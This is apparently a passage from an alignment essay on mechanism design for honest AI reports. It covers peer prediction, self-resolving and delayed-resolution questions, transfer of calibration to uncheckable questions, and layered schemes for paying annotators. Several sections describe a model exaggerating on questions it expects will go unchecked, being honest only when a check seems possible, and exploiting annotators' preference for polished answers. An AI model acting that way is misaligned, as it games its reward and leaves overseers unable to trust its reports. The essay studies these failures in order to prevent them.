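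These results are encouraging, but the simulated workers reported what they saw, and those who made no effort gave independent random answers. The simulation therefore left out the shared quick impressions behind the 2016 theorem. Xu and colleagues accept that such impressions remain a serious problem. They give the example of people who rate a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound, which is easier than working out whether they are true.

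Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) propose a remedy that pays careful experts for predicting what careless ones will say. This assumes that careful experts can also see what the careless ones noticed. For example, a careful grader would report that an essay is weak but predict that most students grading it will pass it for its neat formatting.

Copies of a language model are more like the students in the 2016 model than the simulated workers, because they respond to the same superficial features and make many of the same mistakes. A flat fee is therefore safer for questions the copies answer unchecked, unless a developer has shown that a peer prediction reward doesn't encourage them to agree based on those features.

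### Questions that resolve later

Some questions have no answer today but will have one later. Srinivasan and colleagues cite distant economic and political outcomes as one reason to develop self-resolving markets. A principal could pay experts now according to its own belief, then correct the payment once the outcome is known. If an expert values later money as much as money today, the correction cancels the first payment's incentive to exaggerate, and the expert does best by reporting honestly.

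If the expert discounts later money by 10%, it values the combined payments at 10% of the self-resolving payment plus 90% of the payment based on the outcome. Checking 90% of questions gives the same formula, so in the earlier example the expert's best report is 0.72. If it thinks there is an even chance that the principal will make the correction, its best report is 0.90. The principal can avoid this by paying nothing until the outcome is known, but experts may be unwilling to wait years.

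Waiting for a question to resolve is a problem for the developer, though not for the model. The eight days of training on live forecasts described earlier were possible because the questions resolved quickly. If a question took five years to resolve, the developer would have to store the report and use it to train a much later model, which might never write such a report.

Waiting also differs from random checking because the question often indicates when the answer will arrive. Suppose half the questions resolve within a month and the developer scores the rest against the principal's belief. A model that can distinguish the two groups will learn to report 0.70 on the first and near certainty on the second, whereas a model that can't would report 0.90 on both. The developer therefore couldn't detect the exaggeration on the long-term questions by checking results on the short-term ones.

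### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

If nobody can ever check a certain type of question, the developer can train the model on other types and hope it stays honest on this one. A commenter on *alignment as equilibrium design* argues that when "we want good behavior even when we can't check it", developers must think about generalization, or "moral character", because they can't reward the behaviour they care about.

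The calibration experiment by Damani and colleagues gives some idea of how well calibration carries over to new kinds of question. Adding the Brier score to the reward removed about 92% of the average gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but only 54% on unfamiliar ones. Band and colleagues trained a model on trivia, and it also expressed its confidence more accurately when it wrote biographies, a task it had not been trained on.

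Both results are evidence of transfer between kinds of checkable questions. They concern only stated confidence, which is one part of honesty. They do not show whether a model would keep giving its real evidence when an invented story would be more persuasive. The models were small, and nothing in their training rewarded them for treating uncheckable questions differently.

Researchers can't directly measure a model's accuracy on questions without known answers. They could instead test it on a subject where they know the answers but the evidence available to the model suggests that nobody does. After training the model on other subjects, they could compare its stated probabilities on this one with the truth, and its explanations with the documents it received. If the model answers honestly only when a question looks checkable, it should do worse on this subject than on equally difficult questions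 that look checkable.

The developer may also get better transfer by leaving the uncheckable questions out of training, although no experiment described here tests this. If training includes them and rewards agreement with the principal, a model that is honest only when someone can check can earn more reward than one that is honest everywhere. The two models earn the same reward if those questions are left out.

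### Paying the people who do the checking

Many checks come from human annotators, who may also guess or answer carelessly. Suppose annotators guess on half of the yes-or-no questions and answer the rest correctly, so they are wrong 25% of the time. An expert who believes the probability of "yes" is 0.7 then expects them to say yes 60% of the time, so it does best by reporting 0.6. The correction described earlier handles a known error rate, but careless annotators may all prefer the more polished answer, and a model can learn to exploit that.

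In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan study this problem for annotators who compare pairs of model outputs. In their model, annotators choose how much effort to make and whether to report honestly. They define three requirements for a good payment scheme, which concern uninformed equilibria, honest reporting and effort, and propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can meet all three.

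Giving annotators reason to be honest may also lower the quality of the resulting model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025), who found this tradeoff while studying training methods under which annotators cannot gain by misreporting their preferences.

Paying annotators properly seems to require another set of checks, but the chain of checks can end with trusted evaluators. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) that arranges graders in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and graders in each lower layer earn rewards based on peer prediction. If the top layer has enough incentive to be honest, the next layer does too, and so on down, which makes honesty the only equilibrium.

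If each grader can serve as the standard for ten others, trusted checks on ten people can support 100 in the second layer and 1,000 in the third. The proof works only if graders know which layer they are in. The evaluators at the top must also be able to recognise a correct answer, so the scheme can spread a little ground truth across many questions but cannot supply it for questions that even experts get wrong.
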